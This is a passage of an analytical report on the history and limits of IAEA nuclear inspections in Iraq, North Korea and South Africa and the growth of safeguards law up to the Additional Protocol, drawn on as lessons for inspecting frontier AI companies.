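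The argument that inspectors cannot restrain a great power that has decided to act is difficult to answer. According to Blix, a majority of the Council wanted the inspections to continue. Washington and London argued that existing resolutions already authorised force, and they could veto any resolution that said otherwise. Blix replies that more time would have made the war harder to launch, because inspectors could have visited every site that intelligence agencies suspected and found each one empty. This may be true of Britain and other governments that needed to persuade doubtful parliaments, but the United States was different. In August 2002 its vice-president had already described inspections as useless at best, and in early March 2003 the IAEA had to withdraw its search teams from trading companies in Baghdad because war was about to start.

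## North Korea, 1992 to the present: a finding without enforcement

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. The treaty gave it 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took more than six years, and inspections began only in May 1992. The inspectors worked under an ordinary comprehensive safeguards agreement, without the Chapter VII resolution that backed inspections in Iraq. Their experience is therefore a better guide to what inspectors can do with the powers most states accept.

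North Korea (officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) first had to declare its nuclear material and facilities. Until then, the IAEA had officially known only about a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a test assembly, according to Fischer (1997), *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, an excerpt from a history the IAEA published. The declaration added a home-built 5-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang; two much larger reactors under construction; and a nearly finished "Radiochemical Laboratory".

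The laboratory was really a reprocessing plant. A reactor turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium from highly radioactive waste. North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated all of it from damaged fuel rods in a single run in 1990.

### What the samples showed

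Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste. The proportions of the different plutonium isotopes depend on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. Some plutonium always remains in the waste, so product and waste from the same reprocessing run should have the same proportions, but the samples did not match. The amount of americium in plutonium also shows how long ago it was reprocessed, because reprocessing removes the americium and one plutonium isotope then decays into more of it at a known rate. The IAEA concluded that there had been several runs rather than one.

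In a Security Council briefing that the IAEA (1993) published, Hans Blix, still the Agency's Director General, compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match". The waste implied plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and the plutonium implied waste that inspectors had not seen. The analysis could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams, which would be a laboratory experiment, or kilograms, which might be a bomb.

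Looking for the waste made sense. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two places at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores. One was a building near the reprocessing plant. Two IAEA officials had visited it in September 1992 and found only one storey, which contained military equipment, but images taken during its construction showed a lower floor that landscaping now hid. At the other site, the North Koreans had covered the apparent store with earth, removed the road and planted trees. The site's layout resembled that of the waste site at Tuwaitha in Iraq.

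The September visit was voluntary. North Korea's atomic energy minister had invited Agency officials to see any site they liked, including sites missing from the declaration, which went beyond what routine inspection allowed. Blix first tried to use the same invitation to return and take samples, because he thought this would be less dramatic than a special inspection. North Korea neither refused nor agreed, which in practice ended the open invitation.

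### The special inspection request

On 9 February 1993 Blix made a formal request for a special inspection. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), he asked for two things:

- information to explain the inconsistencies, including historical operating records and records of waste and where it had gone
- access to the two suspected waste sites, with permission to take samples.

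The Agency had never before requested a special inspection of an undeclared site. North Korea objected that both sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear work, and that the Agency had used intelligence from a third party, the United States. The Agency replied that being military did not exempt a site from inspection when there was reason to think it held nuclear waste. It offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, provided inspectors could still take their samples.

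The complaint about intelligence had some political force, as it had in Iraq, but the Agency's own samples had already shown that the declaration was wrong. It needed the American photographs to know where to look next.

The legal text gave North Korea a little room to argue, because the Agency obtains access to additional locations "in agreement with" the state. The Board removed that room on 25 February. After seeing the satellite pictures in a closed session, it declared the access essential and urgent and gave North Korea a month. (Fischer says three months, but the Agency's report to its members says one.)

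North Korea replied on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors during "Team Spirit", an American–South Korean military exercise. Two days later it announced that it would withdraw from the NPT. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the Agency could not verify that no material had been diverted to weapons, and it reported both findings to the Security Council. Twenty-eight Board members voted in favour, China and Libya voted against, and four members abstained.

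The inspections succeeded at detection. Inspectors had been in the country for less than a year when a mismatch in small samples exposed a false declaration. The Board acted within two months of the formal request. Blix told the Council that its backing was now "required to protect the effectiveness and continued credibility" of safeguards.

### Resolution 825 and the threat of war

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 825 (1993)*, adopted on 11 May, called on North Korea to honour its treaty obligations and comply with its safeguards agreement. It asked Blix to keep consulting with North Korea and urged other governments to encourage a positive response. It set no deadline or penalty and did not refer to Chapter VII. Thirteen members voted for it, and China and Pakistan abstained. China opposed sanctions and wanted the dispute settled through dialogue. Because China could veto stronger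 measures, the Council could do little more than ask North Korea to comply.

The United States took over the negotiations. On 11 June, one day before North Korea's withdrawal would have taken effect, American diplomats persuaded it to suspend the withdrawal and accept inspection of its seven declared sites. But North Korea let inspectors do little more than maintain their cameras and seals. It called this "continuity of safeguards" and claimed a special status under the treaty because it had only suspended its withdrawal. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (1994), North Korea cited an American negotiator's message as proof that Washington accepted these narrower inspections. The Agency had lost control of the discussion about its own mandate. By December 1993 Blix was reporting that the permitted work no longer gave meaningful assurance about even the declared plants.

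The fuel in the reactor at Yongbyon offered another way to answer the question. North Korea said it was the original fuel. If it had secretly replaced the fuel in earlier years, the old rods could have supplied more plutonium. Inspectors could check by measuring selected rods as they were removed, because a rod's radioactivity shows how long it has been in the reactor. To do this, they had to know where in the core each rod had been. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel so quickly and haphazardly that the check became virtually impossible.

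The Board responded on 10 June by suspending all non-medical technical assistance, one of the few penalties the IAEA can impose by itself. Three days later North Korea withdrew from the Agency. On 16 June the United States proposed a series of increasingly severe UN sanctions. North Korea repeated that it would treat sanctions as war, and the Pentagon was already preparing plans to strike Yongbyon. The Council never voted on the proposal, so nobody knows whether China would have vetoed it.

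North Korea shows that a violator can lower q, the chance of punishment after detection, by making punishment dangerous for the governments that impose it. The earlier model omits this because it treats q as dependent only on the Council. Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery, so even a government that wanted to enforce the treaty had to decide whether access to two waste stores was worth risking a war.

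### The Agreed Framework

Former US President Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in mid-June and came back with an offer from Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, to stop refuelling the reactor and let inspectors stay. Kim died a few weeks later, but talks continued, and on 21 October 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. Its main terms were a series of exchanges:

| North Korea would | The United States would |
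|---|---|
| Freeze the 5-megawatt reactor, the reprocessing plant, the fuel plant and both unfinished reactors | Supply heavy fuel oil to make up for lost energy |
| Let the IAEA monitor the freeze | Give formal assurances against the use of nuclear weapons |
| Eventually dismantle the frozen plants | Arrange two 1,000-megawatt light-water reactors, at a cost of about $4 billion |
| Remain in the NPT and comply fully with safeguards at a later stage | Move towards diplomatic relations and easier trade |

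North Korea would not have to take every step the IAEA thought necessary to check its 1992 declaration until that later stage, when a significant part of the reactor project was complete but key nuclear components had not yet been delivered. Observers expected this to delay access to the two waste sites by at least five to seven years. Fischer says that the Agency was clearly unhappy about this, and that the United States had decided it could live with uncertainty about past plutonium production but not with further production.

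The Security Council asked the IAEA to monitor the freeze, and inspectors stayed at Yongbyon continuously for eight years. This counts against the claim that inspection needs a Council willing to enforce it. North Korea accepted these inspectors because it wanted what the United States had offered.

A small change to the model shows both why this could work and where it was weak. Suppose that the Council never acts, so q is zero, but a government receives a reward B that it loses if inspectors detect cheating. Complying brings B. Cheating brings G for certain, plus B if nobody notices, or G + (1 − p) × B. Complying is therefore the better choice when

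p × B > G

If G is 10 and B is 15, p must exceed about 0.67. At the frozen plants, which had resident inspectors, seals and cameras, p was probably close to 1. In a building that inspectors did not know about, p was far lower, so the same reward could not deter anyone there. Freezing the plutonium plants therefore left North Korea with a reason to try another route to the bomb.

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea later denied having said this, but in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant.

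The reward was also slow to arrive. The builders were supposed to finish the first light-water reactor in 2003, but they poured its first concrete only in August 2002. Meanwhile, the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) records 17 rounds of technical talks with no progress on the main issues. The Agency had estimated in 2000 that it would need three to four years to check the original declaration. To finish before the first key reactor components were due in mid-2005, it had to start by mid-2002 at the latest, but North Korea had not agreed even to discuss the work. The Agreed Framework would probably have reached a crisis over inspection anyway.

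The 1994 Agreed Framework collapsed in a dispute over uranium enrichment. The consortium building the reactors suspended oil deliveries to North Korea from December 2002. North Korea lifted the freeze on its nuclear facilities. On 22 December it began cutting the IAEA's seals and disabling the agency's cameras, and five days later it ordered the inspectors to leave.

### Withdrawal from the treaty

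On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. Article X of the treaty lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but requires three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council. North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Many governments disputed this, since the treaty does not mention suspending a notice and restarting it a decade later. The parties have never formally settled North Korea's status.

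Whether North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT was valid matters because its safeguards agreement lasts only as long as its membership. If the withdrawal was valid, the Agency lost its comprehensive mandate. A 1977 agreement did not depend on the NPT, but it covered only the Soviet-supplied research reactor and the test assembly.

Unlike a state that cheats in secret, a state that gives notice of withdrawal has announced what it is doing, so the quality of inspection no longer matters and the outcome depends on how other states respond. The three-month notice period is meant to give them time to respond. It can also give the departing state something to bargain with, as in 1993, when North Korea went from refusing an inspection to negotiating directly with the United States in three months. The Independent reported that North Korea's representative in Geneva had told reporters that if the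 Agency kept asking for a special inspection, his country would be forced not to carry out its obligations under the safeguards agreement.

The right to withdraw from the treaty is a serious defect even though only one state has used it. Most governments value the treaty's protection from their neighbours, and leaving would signal an interest in weapons. Perhaps fewer would have joined if they could never leave. But a state that has already broken the rules cares less about its reputation, and that is where inspectors most need a lasting mandate. In *Agenda item 6(a)*, a statement to the Board by Australia's representative, Biggs (2025) recalls international opposition to North Korea renouncing its obligations after the Board had found it in non-compliance. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed in Resolution 1887 that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing.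 This preserves the legal complaint but does not let inspectors return.

The Board referred North Korea to the Council for a second time on 12 February 2003, by 31 votes to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining and China this time voting in favour. The Council discussed the matter in April and took no action. It had spent the winter arguing over Iraq, which had admitted inspectors and had no nuclear programme. North Korea had expelled its inspectors, and in 2003 it said that it had reprocessed the fuel it had unloaded in 1994. The United States invaded Iraq but joined talks with North Korea, a difference that any government deciding whether to accept inspections could hardly have missed.

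### Sanctions after the first test

North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later, more than thirteen years after the first referral, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII. The resolution banned trade in major weapons, nuclear and missile technology and luxury goods, and froze the assets of people and companies linked to the programmes.

Resolution 1718 also repaired the IAEA's legal mandate. The Council required North Korea to follow the rules that apply to NPT parties and the terms of its old safeguards agreement, and to give the IAEA any further access to people, documents, equipment and facilities that the Agency considered necessary. These duties come from the UN Charter, so they do not end when a state leaves the NPT. They give inspectors more legal authority than Blix had in 1993, but no inspector has been able to use it in full.

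Inspectors returned in July 2007 under a deal among the two Koreas, China, Japan, Russia and the United States. Their job was again limited, this time to monitoring and verifying the shutdown of the plants at Yongbyon. In April 2009 the Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, and North Korea responded by expelling the inspectors. It tested a second nuclear device the following month. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since.

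The Council kept adding sanctions until the end of 2017, by which time they covered most of North Korea's exports and limited its oil imports. China and Russia voted for all of these measures but vetoed a new round in 2022.

A panel of experts had monitored the sanctions since 2009. It could not inspect anything in North Korea, but it examined shipping records, financial transactions and seized cargo elsewhere, and reported violators to the Council. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. The panel ended on 30 April. Russia argued that the sanctions were outdated and needed regular review. It also had a more immediate interest, because the panel was investigating reports that North Korea had supplied weapons for Russia's war in Ukraine. Eleven governments later set up a monitoring team without a UN mandate.

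The sanctions remain in force. They have no expiry date, so lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The panel needed renewing every year, so Russia could end it alone by vetoing the renewal. If an inspectorate's mandate also expires regularly, any permanent member could end it the same way, even if all five supported it at the start.

### What the Agency can see in 2026

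The IAEA now monitors North Korea through satellite images and published material. In a report of 28 August 2026, it identified a second uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon by comparing construction images with state media photographs of a visit by Kim Jong Un. The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* reports that the building could hold up to 28 cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium. A new annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, also showed signs of having started operating in January.

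On 18 November Rafael Grossi, the Agency's current Director General, told the Board that North Korea had built another extension to the original Yongbyon enrichment plant. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that work began in mid-September and the exterior was complete by late October. 24 Chasa's *МААЕ* (2026), a Bulgarian account of the same statement, adds that the 5-megawatt reactor is probably still running, in its seventh fuel cycle, and that a light-water reactor has been operating since April.

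Outside observation has improved a great deal since 1993, but it has limits. The Agency could not confirm how many centrifuges each cascade contains, how well they perform or how much they run, according to Financial News (2026). The photographs from inside the new plant are available because North Korea chose to publish them. In 1992 inspectors could use small samples to show that a declaration was false. Today the Agency can date the completion of a building's roof to within a few weeks but has to guess at the building's output.

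Estimates of the arsenal are therefore rough. Euronews (2026) reported in April that Grossi spoke of "a few dozen warheads." The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* cites the Federation of American Scientists' March estimate of about 60. North Korea says the matter is closed, and its mission in Vienna stated in 2025 that the Agency had no legal right to interfere with a nuclear-weapon state outside the NPT.

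### Would earlier sanctions have worked?

One argument for acting in 1993 is that North Korea had perhaps a few kilograms of undeclared plutonium and had not yet tested a weapon. Its economy was also unusually vulnerable because the country had just lost its Soviet patron. Fischer regarded the Council's reluctance to act as perhaps the most serious problem the crisis exposed, because its members had declared in January 1992 that they would take appropriate measures if the IAEA notified them of a violation. The sanctions that came after 2006 are a poor test of what earlier ones might have done, since a finished weapon is much harder to give up than an unfinished programme.

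North Korea made concessions in June 1993, hours before its withdrawal was due to take effect, and again in June 1994, while sanctions were under discussion. Both times, it was also getting something it wanted from the United States. The record cannot show whether the pressure or the offer led to the concessions, and it may have taken both.

Effective sanctions were arguably unavailable. China could have vetoed them, or abstained and then undermined them by continuing to trade across the border. North Korea said it would go to war, and although this may have been a bluff, wrongly treating it as one would have been catastrophic for South Korea. Critics of the Agreed Framework complained that it rewarded North Korea for stopping what it had already promised not to do, but Fischer notes that none of them seemed able to offer a credible alternative.

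The freeze also achieved a good deal. Fischer reports that the 50-megawatt reactor, which North Korea had expected to complete in 1995, could have produced 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads. At that rate, it would have produced enough for 35 to 70 warheads from 1996 to 2002. That is a high estimate, since the reactor might have started late or run badly. But North Korea never finished it, even after the freeze ended, and its arsenal today is probably no larger than what this reactor might have supplied by 2002.

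The freeze was probably better than the sanctions North Korea might have faced in 1994. The stronger criticism is that the Council did not try in 1993 to make North Korea's safeguards duties binding under Chapter VII, whether or not the country stayed in the NPT. It could have tried this without imposing any sanctions, though China might have blocked that too. Since North Korea has ignored the same demand in Resolution 1718 for twenty years, a binding resolution would also have needed either a penalty that China would help enforce or a reward that North Korea was afraid to lose.

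## From single reactors to whole states: how nuclear inspection rights grew, 1959–1997

The safeguards agreement that North Korea brought into force in 1992 gave inspectors much broader rights than the IAEA had in its early years, though narrower ones than most states accept now. The Agency started by checking individual supplies of fuel and later asked about a country's whole nuclear industry. This history is useful to anyone designing a new inspectorate, because governments that refuse broad inspection at the start might accept a little and add to it later. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds some encouragement in the fact that all the strongest nuclear verification systems came after weaker ones.

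### Inspection as a condition of supply

The IAEA first applied safeguards in 1959, when Japan accepted inspection along with three tonnes of natural uranium that it obtained through the Agency for a research reactor. In 1961 the Agency adopted its first general rules, INFCIRC/26, which covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat. It added larger reactors in 1964 and replaced the rules with INFCIRC/66 in 1965. It extended the new rules in 1966 to reprocessing plants and in 1968 to plants that convert uranium or make fuel.

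INFCIRC/66 applied only to particular items (text reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026). An item could come under safeguards because the Agency had supplied it, because a supplier and its customer had asked the Agency to safeguard their deal, or because a state had volunteered it. In practice, most of the pressure for safeguards came from suppliers, above all the United States, and a country that could not build its own reactor had little choice but to accept them. The Soviet Union opposed the system at first but accepted it in 1963.

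Safeguards followed the material, so inspectors could check any plutonium produced in a safeguarded reactor or from safeguarded fuel in another reactor. Otherwise, they had no access to what a country built for itself or bought without conditions. At a reprocessing plant that was not itself under safeguards, the state and the Agency could agree to limit inspectors to the fuel store until safeguarded fuel moved further into the plant. The inspectors' rights there ended once none of that fuel remained.

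The rules also rationed visits according to how useful the material would be for a bomb. The unit was the "effective kilogram". For plutonium this is simply the weight, and for uranium enriched to 1% or more it is

weight in kilograms × (enrichment)²

A reactor with up to one effective kilogram got no routine inspections. Above that, the maximum number of routine inspections per year was the number of effective kilograms divided by five, rounded up, and above 60 effective kilograms the Agency had a right of access at all times. Under these rules, 1,000 kilograms of ordinary reactor fuel at 4% enrichment counted as 1.6 effective kilograms and allowed one inspection a year, while 25 kilograms of uranium at 90% enrichment counted as about 20.3 and allowed five.

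Inspectors had strong rights over the few things they could inspect. At the largest facilities, they could arrive without notice when effective safeguards required it. The Agency could also make a special inspection whenever a report or an unforeseen event seemed to make one necessary, and tell the Board of Governors afterwards.

### Wider coverage, shallower access

The NPT replaced the supplier's condition with a treaty bargain. States that gave up nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards were promised access to peaceful technology, and the nuclear-weapon states committed to negotiate on disarmament. In 1970 the Board set up a committee open to all IAEA members to write the inspection rules. The committee finished in ten months, and the Board approved the result, INFCIRC/153, by consensus in April 1971.

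The Agency now had to safeguard even the material in plants a state had built without help. This greatly extended its coverage, but it came with new limits on what inspectors could do inside each plant.

The main limit is on where inspectors may go. On routine visits they have access only to "strategic points" and to the accounting and operating records. The Agency selects these points when it examines the plant's design, then agrees on them with the state. Together, the points are supposed to provide the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards under normal conditions. In a fuel factory, they might be the place where uranium arrives, the scales and the product store. Inspectors have no routine right to enter other buildings, such as an unfamiliar one across the road.

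INFCIRC/153 also capped the effort. A reactor can receive at most 50 person-days of routine inspection a year. For a plant holding plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, with E effective kilograms, the ceiling is

30 × √E person-days a year, or 450 if that is higher

The ceiling is 600 person-days for 400 effective kilograms and 1,200 for 1,600, so quadrupling the material only doubles the inspection allowed. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice at sensitive plants and a week elsewhere, but they may make some routine visits unannounced.

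Special inspections could now reach undeclared places, but the Agency had to consult the state first and get access "in agreement with" it, the phrase North Korea exploited in 1993. Under INFCIRC/66, the Agency had been able to decide on such inspections by itself. The compromise is understandable because a government opening its whole industry had more to protect than one opening a single imported reactor.

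Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, describe INFCIRC/153 as a compromise among governments that disagreed about how intrusive inspectors should be. The negotiators thought the hardest part of making a bomb was getting the nuclear material, so they concentrated on measuring it. Several things stayed partly or wholly out of sight:

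- uranium that was not yet pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, such as the concentrate that comes from ore-processing plants
- research and manufacturing that used no nuclear material, including the production of centrifuges
- small quantities that the Agency had exempted, and waste on which safeguards had ended
- trade in nuclear equipment
- new plants, which a state did not have to report until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

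Iraq used all of these gaps, sometimes without breaking the rules. It had no firm duty to report several large plants that were still under construction when the Gulf War began.

### Correct and complete

A state's declaration is correct if everything it lists is there in the stated amounts, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The opening paragraphs of INFCIRC/153 require both, because they refer to all nuclear material and not just the material a state declares. The procedures in the rest of the document are much better suited to checking correctness than completeness.

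Rosenthal and colleagues put part of the blame on the text and part on habit. The Agency had a continuing right to recheck the design of a plant after it opened, for example, but rarely did so. It did not systematically read published material about states' nuclear work either. They suspect that everyone assumed national intelligence services would spot a secret plant and report it. In the year before the Gulf War, governments were intercepting Iraq's purchases for its centrifuge programme, and they did not give the IAEA evidence it could use. (They may not have known where in Iraq the equipment was going.)

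The Agency's legal access did not widen between 1971 and 1991, even after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with the help of technology it had imported for peaceful purposes. Supplier governments responded to the test by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their export rules.

### South Africa

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 after running uranium enrichment plants for years without safeguards. Many governments assumed it had tried to build a bomb. In September the IAEA's General Conference asked the Director General to verify that the country's declaration was complete, and he sent a team of senior inspectors.

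The government let inspectors visit any location they considered necessary and take environmental samples, which went well beyond what its safeguards agreement required. But its first declaration did not mention weapons. Rosenthal and colleagues think the government arguably had no duty to mention them, provided it no longer had any weapons or undeclared material.

The inspectors came across a nuclear test shaft at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert, hidden under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance. They also came across an abandoned building just outside the fence of the Pelindaba nuclear centre, designed for experiments with small chain reactions. The team asked about both, and about discrepancies in the uranium accounts. These questions contributed to South Africa's announcement in 1993 that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. South Africa then invited the IAEA to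 verify this too. The Agency added weapons experts to the team, and they interviewed people who had managed and worked on the programme.

Checking past enrichment is difficult even with this much help. An enrichment plant splits its feed into a product that is richer in uranium-235 and a waste that is poorer in it. No uranium-235 disappears, so the amount of product must be

P = F × (f − w) / (p − w)

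where F is the weight of the feed, and f, p and w are the proportions of uranium-235 in feed, product and waste. Take an invented plant that has processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium (f = 0.71%) into product at 90%. If the waste contains 0.30%, the plant has made about 457 kilograms of product. If the waste contains 0.33%, it has made about 424. The difference of 33 kilograms contains more than the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

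A government could therefore hide a weapon's worth of material in a tiny misstatement about waste from years earlier. To catch it, inspectors need waste samples, operating records and people who remember how the plant ran. With South Africa's cooperation, the IAEA concluded that it had no indication of missing material. That is probably the most inspectors can say about the completeness of any country's declaration, though it does not prove that nothing was missing.

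South Africa shows that inspectors don't always need full legal authority backed by a threat. They had neither there, yet they learned more than the inspectors in North Korea. However, the South African government had already given up its weapons and wanted others to believe it. Romania had a similar motive when it asked the IAEA for a special inspection to clear up what its previous government had done. South Africa gave the Agency a working example of how to check that a declaration is complete when a government wants to help. The Agency still had to get similar access from governments with less to gain.

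### Using the rights already in hand

Hans Blix started with powers the Agency already had. In November 1991 he asked the Board to confirm that the Agency could carry out special inspections at undeclared places. The Board did so in February 1992, but added that these inspections should happen only on "rare occasions". It avoided the question of whether the Agency could act on foreign intelligence, and Germany and Belgium complained about the omission at the same meeting. A year later the Board accepted American satellite photographs of North Korea as evidence, which settled the matter in practice.

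The rule on new plants was more contentious. Blix wanted governments to tell the Agency as soon as they decided to build. Germany, Canada, Egypt and Cuba said it was hard to know what information would be relevant so early, and India and Zaire thought collecting it would be a costly burden. Argentina and Brazil suggested providing the information in stages, and the Board approved a version of that in 1992. The 180-day rule had been in the Subsidiary Arrangements, the technical annexes to each safeguards agreement, so changing it required each state's consent but no amendment to the agreement itself.

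In January 1992 the Secretariat proposed that states report imports, exports and production of nuclear material and sensitive equipment. Inspectors would check that equipment had reached the declared plant and was still there. Canada, China, Russia and the United States doubted that the checks would be worth the money. Blix asked how much governments would pay for confidence that nobody was cheating. Evidently they would not pay enough for the original plan, since by 1993 it had become a voluntary reporting scheme with no routine verification.

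### Programme 93+2

The Agency's advisory group on safeguards sent the Board broader recommendations in 1993, and the Secretariat created Programme 93+2 to develop them. The name refers to the programme's two-year timetable, which began in 1993 and would produce results in time for the 1995 conference where NPT members had to decide whether to extend the treaty. A programme manager and six task officers worked with the Agency's legal and external relations staff to assess what each measure would achieve, what it would cost and whether it was lawful. The Agency also tested measures in the field and consulted governments throughout.

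The proposals fell into two groups, depending on whether INFCIRC/153 already allowed them. The Agency could start using the allowed measures soon, with at most some practical arrangements to agree, while the others needed new legal consent from each state. The table shows the main measures of 1991–1997, including the Board's earlier decisions, and which group each belonged to.

| Possible under existing agreements | Needing new consent |
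|---|---|
| Environmental samples wherever inspectors already had access | Environmental samples anywhere else in the country |
| Earlier notice of new plants | Declarations about mines, waste and research that uses no nuclear material |
| Rechecking the design of a plant throughout its life | Access to every building on a nuclear site |
| Using published sources and information from other governments | Binding reports on equipment manufacturing and exports |

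Environmental sampling is the best example of what the IAEA could do without new law. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in individual dust particles. A single particle can show that someone nearby has enriched uranium further than the state admits. Only intelligence services had used this method before the IAEA tried it in Iraq, and in 1995 the Board accepted its use at any place inspectors could already enter.

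The division was sensible because it kept the slower measures from delaying the quick ones, but the most urgent measures were mostly in the slow group. A dust sample from a declared laboratory may reveal secret work in the next building, but it is unlikely to reveal a factory on the other side of the country, where Iraq had put its largest plants.

In June 1996 the Secretariat submitted a draft protocol containing the measures that needed consent. The Board passed it to a new committee, again open to every member, which met from July 1996 to April 1997. The Board approved the final text, INFCIRC/540, in May.

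### What the Additional Protocol adds

A state with an Additional Protocol must declare its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle, the factories that make items such as centrifuge parts, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years, as well as its nuclear material. It must also supply a map of each nuclear site and explain what every building is for. Most of this is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, with updates each May. The state reports exports of listed equipment every quarter.

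These declarations help even when inspectors never visit. One country's export report shows what another country has bought, and if a research programme suddenly disappears from the annual update, inspectors have reason to ask why.

Inspectors may then use what the Protocol calls complementary access. What they can do depends on where they are going.

| Location | Reason for the visit | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot provide access |
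|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site | To check that nothing is undeclared | Look, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals | No alternative allowed |
| Mines, uranium stocks, exempted material and certain waste | To check that nothing is undeclared | Look, count and measure material, take samples, read relevant records | No alternative allowed |
| Declared research and manufacturing places away from nuclear sites | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Look, take environmental samples, measure radiation, read production and shipping records | State must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency by other means |
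| Anywhere else in the country | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples; look further only if these leave the question open | State must make every reasonable effort nearby or by other means |

Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice. If they are already visiting a site, they can ask to see another building there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. This leaves little time to move equipment, though two hours would probably have been enough at the Iraqi camp where calutron parts vanished. The Agency has to give its reasons in writing. It normally lets the state explain any inconsistency before asking to visit, but it can skip that step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

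Inspections at two hours' notice depend on rules for approving inspectors and issuing visas, because an inspector still waiting in Vienna for a visa cannot arrive that quickly. Under INFCIRC/153 a state has to accept each inspector, but under the Protocol an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months. The Protocol also requires the state to issue visas that last at least a year and allow repeated entry.

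Managed access is the host state's main protection. The state can ask for arrangements that keep inspectors from learning commercial secrets or anything that would help someone build a bomb, or that meet safety and security rules. A company might cover a control panel or choose the inspectors' route through a workshop. These arrangements must not stop the Agency from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that nothing is hidden. A state and an inspector could easily disagree about whether an arrangement is too restrictive, and the Protocol provides no neutral party on site to settle the dispute.

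The Agency also must not check the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it cannot visit every factory. It cannot take air or water samples across a whole region until the Board approves the method. The equipment lists leave out dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and other uses, and equipment for turning nuclear material into a weapon. The United States had wanted states to report dual-use goods, but that idea was dropped before the 1996 draft.

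Still, the Protocol made it less confrontational to ask to visit an undeclared place. Under INFCIRC/153, such a request meant a special inspection, which governments had come to see as an accusation. With complementary access, an inspector can ask about a building because the map and the satellite picture do not match.

States choose whether to conclude a Protocol, but the IAEA notes that it binds them once it is in force. By the end of 2025, Protocols were in force in 144 countries, though a few countries with substantial nuclear programmes still refuse to conclude one.

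### Why the rights grew when they did

Practice often came before law in the 1990s. Inspectors took environmental samples in Iraq under the Security Council's orders and in South Africa by invitation before the Board approved the method and the Protocol extended it. The voluntary reporting scheme of 1993 is an even clearer case, because the Protocol's list of equipment whose export a state must report is exactly the list that governments had been using voluntarily. Limited and voluntary access can become an obligation, and trying it first seems to make the obligation easier to accept.

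A modest inspectorate will not necessarily grow by itself. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects early AI institutions to generate their own pressure to close loopholes. The IAEA's first two decades under INFCIRC/153 are poor evidence for this. Its staff could have rechecked plant designs and requested special inspections, but mostly did neither. If anything, routine led the Agency to see its job as narrower than the legal text allowed.

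Baker's observation that strong systems followed weak ones also needs some care, because it starts from the successes. The strong systems may all have had weak predecessors, but many weak arrangements never became strong. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and decades later their safeguards still covered only specified items. During the talks of the 1990s, states in this position worked to keep the new measures from applying to them.

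A crisis explains the Protocol better than it explains the earlier steps. Nobody had caught a state cheating on IAEA safeguards when INFCIRC/66 replaced INFCIRC/26, and the NPT came from a general fear that many more countries would soon have the bomb. But it is hard to imagine the Protocol without Iraq. Rosenthal and colleagues add that defeat left Iraq, the state with the most obvious reason to object, unable to influence the debate in Vienna.

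Great powers backed inspections at every stage. The early system grew out of conditions the United States placed on nuclear supplies, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly promoted the NPT, and Rosenthal and colleagues call American leadership essential to the Protocol. They worked at or for American laboratories, and the US government paid for their study, so readers might discount their view a little. But the German researcher Oliver Meier, whom they cite, similarly reports that Germany stalled on the new measures until President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl.

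This sponsorship was diplomatic, and the Security Council did not order any state to sign an Additional Protocol. The Board cannot refer a state to the Council merely for declining one. The great powers could also easily support the Protocol because most of the inspections would take place in other countries. Governments with large civilian industries noticed this, and the Protocol could not have passed until the five nuclear-weapon states agreed to accept some of its measures themselves. The United States accepted all of them, while China and Russia accepted only those that concerned their dealings with states without nuclear weapons. Inspections of the most advanced AI companies would have to take place mainly in the United States and China, so the obvious sponsors would be asking for inspections of their own firms.

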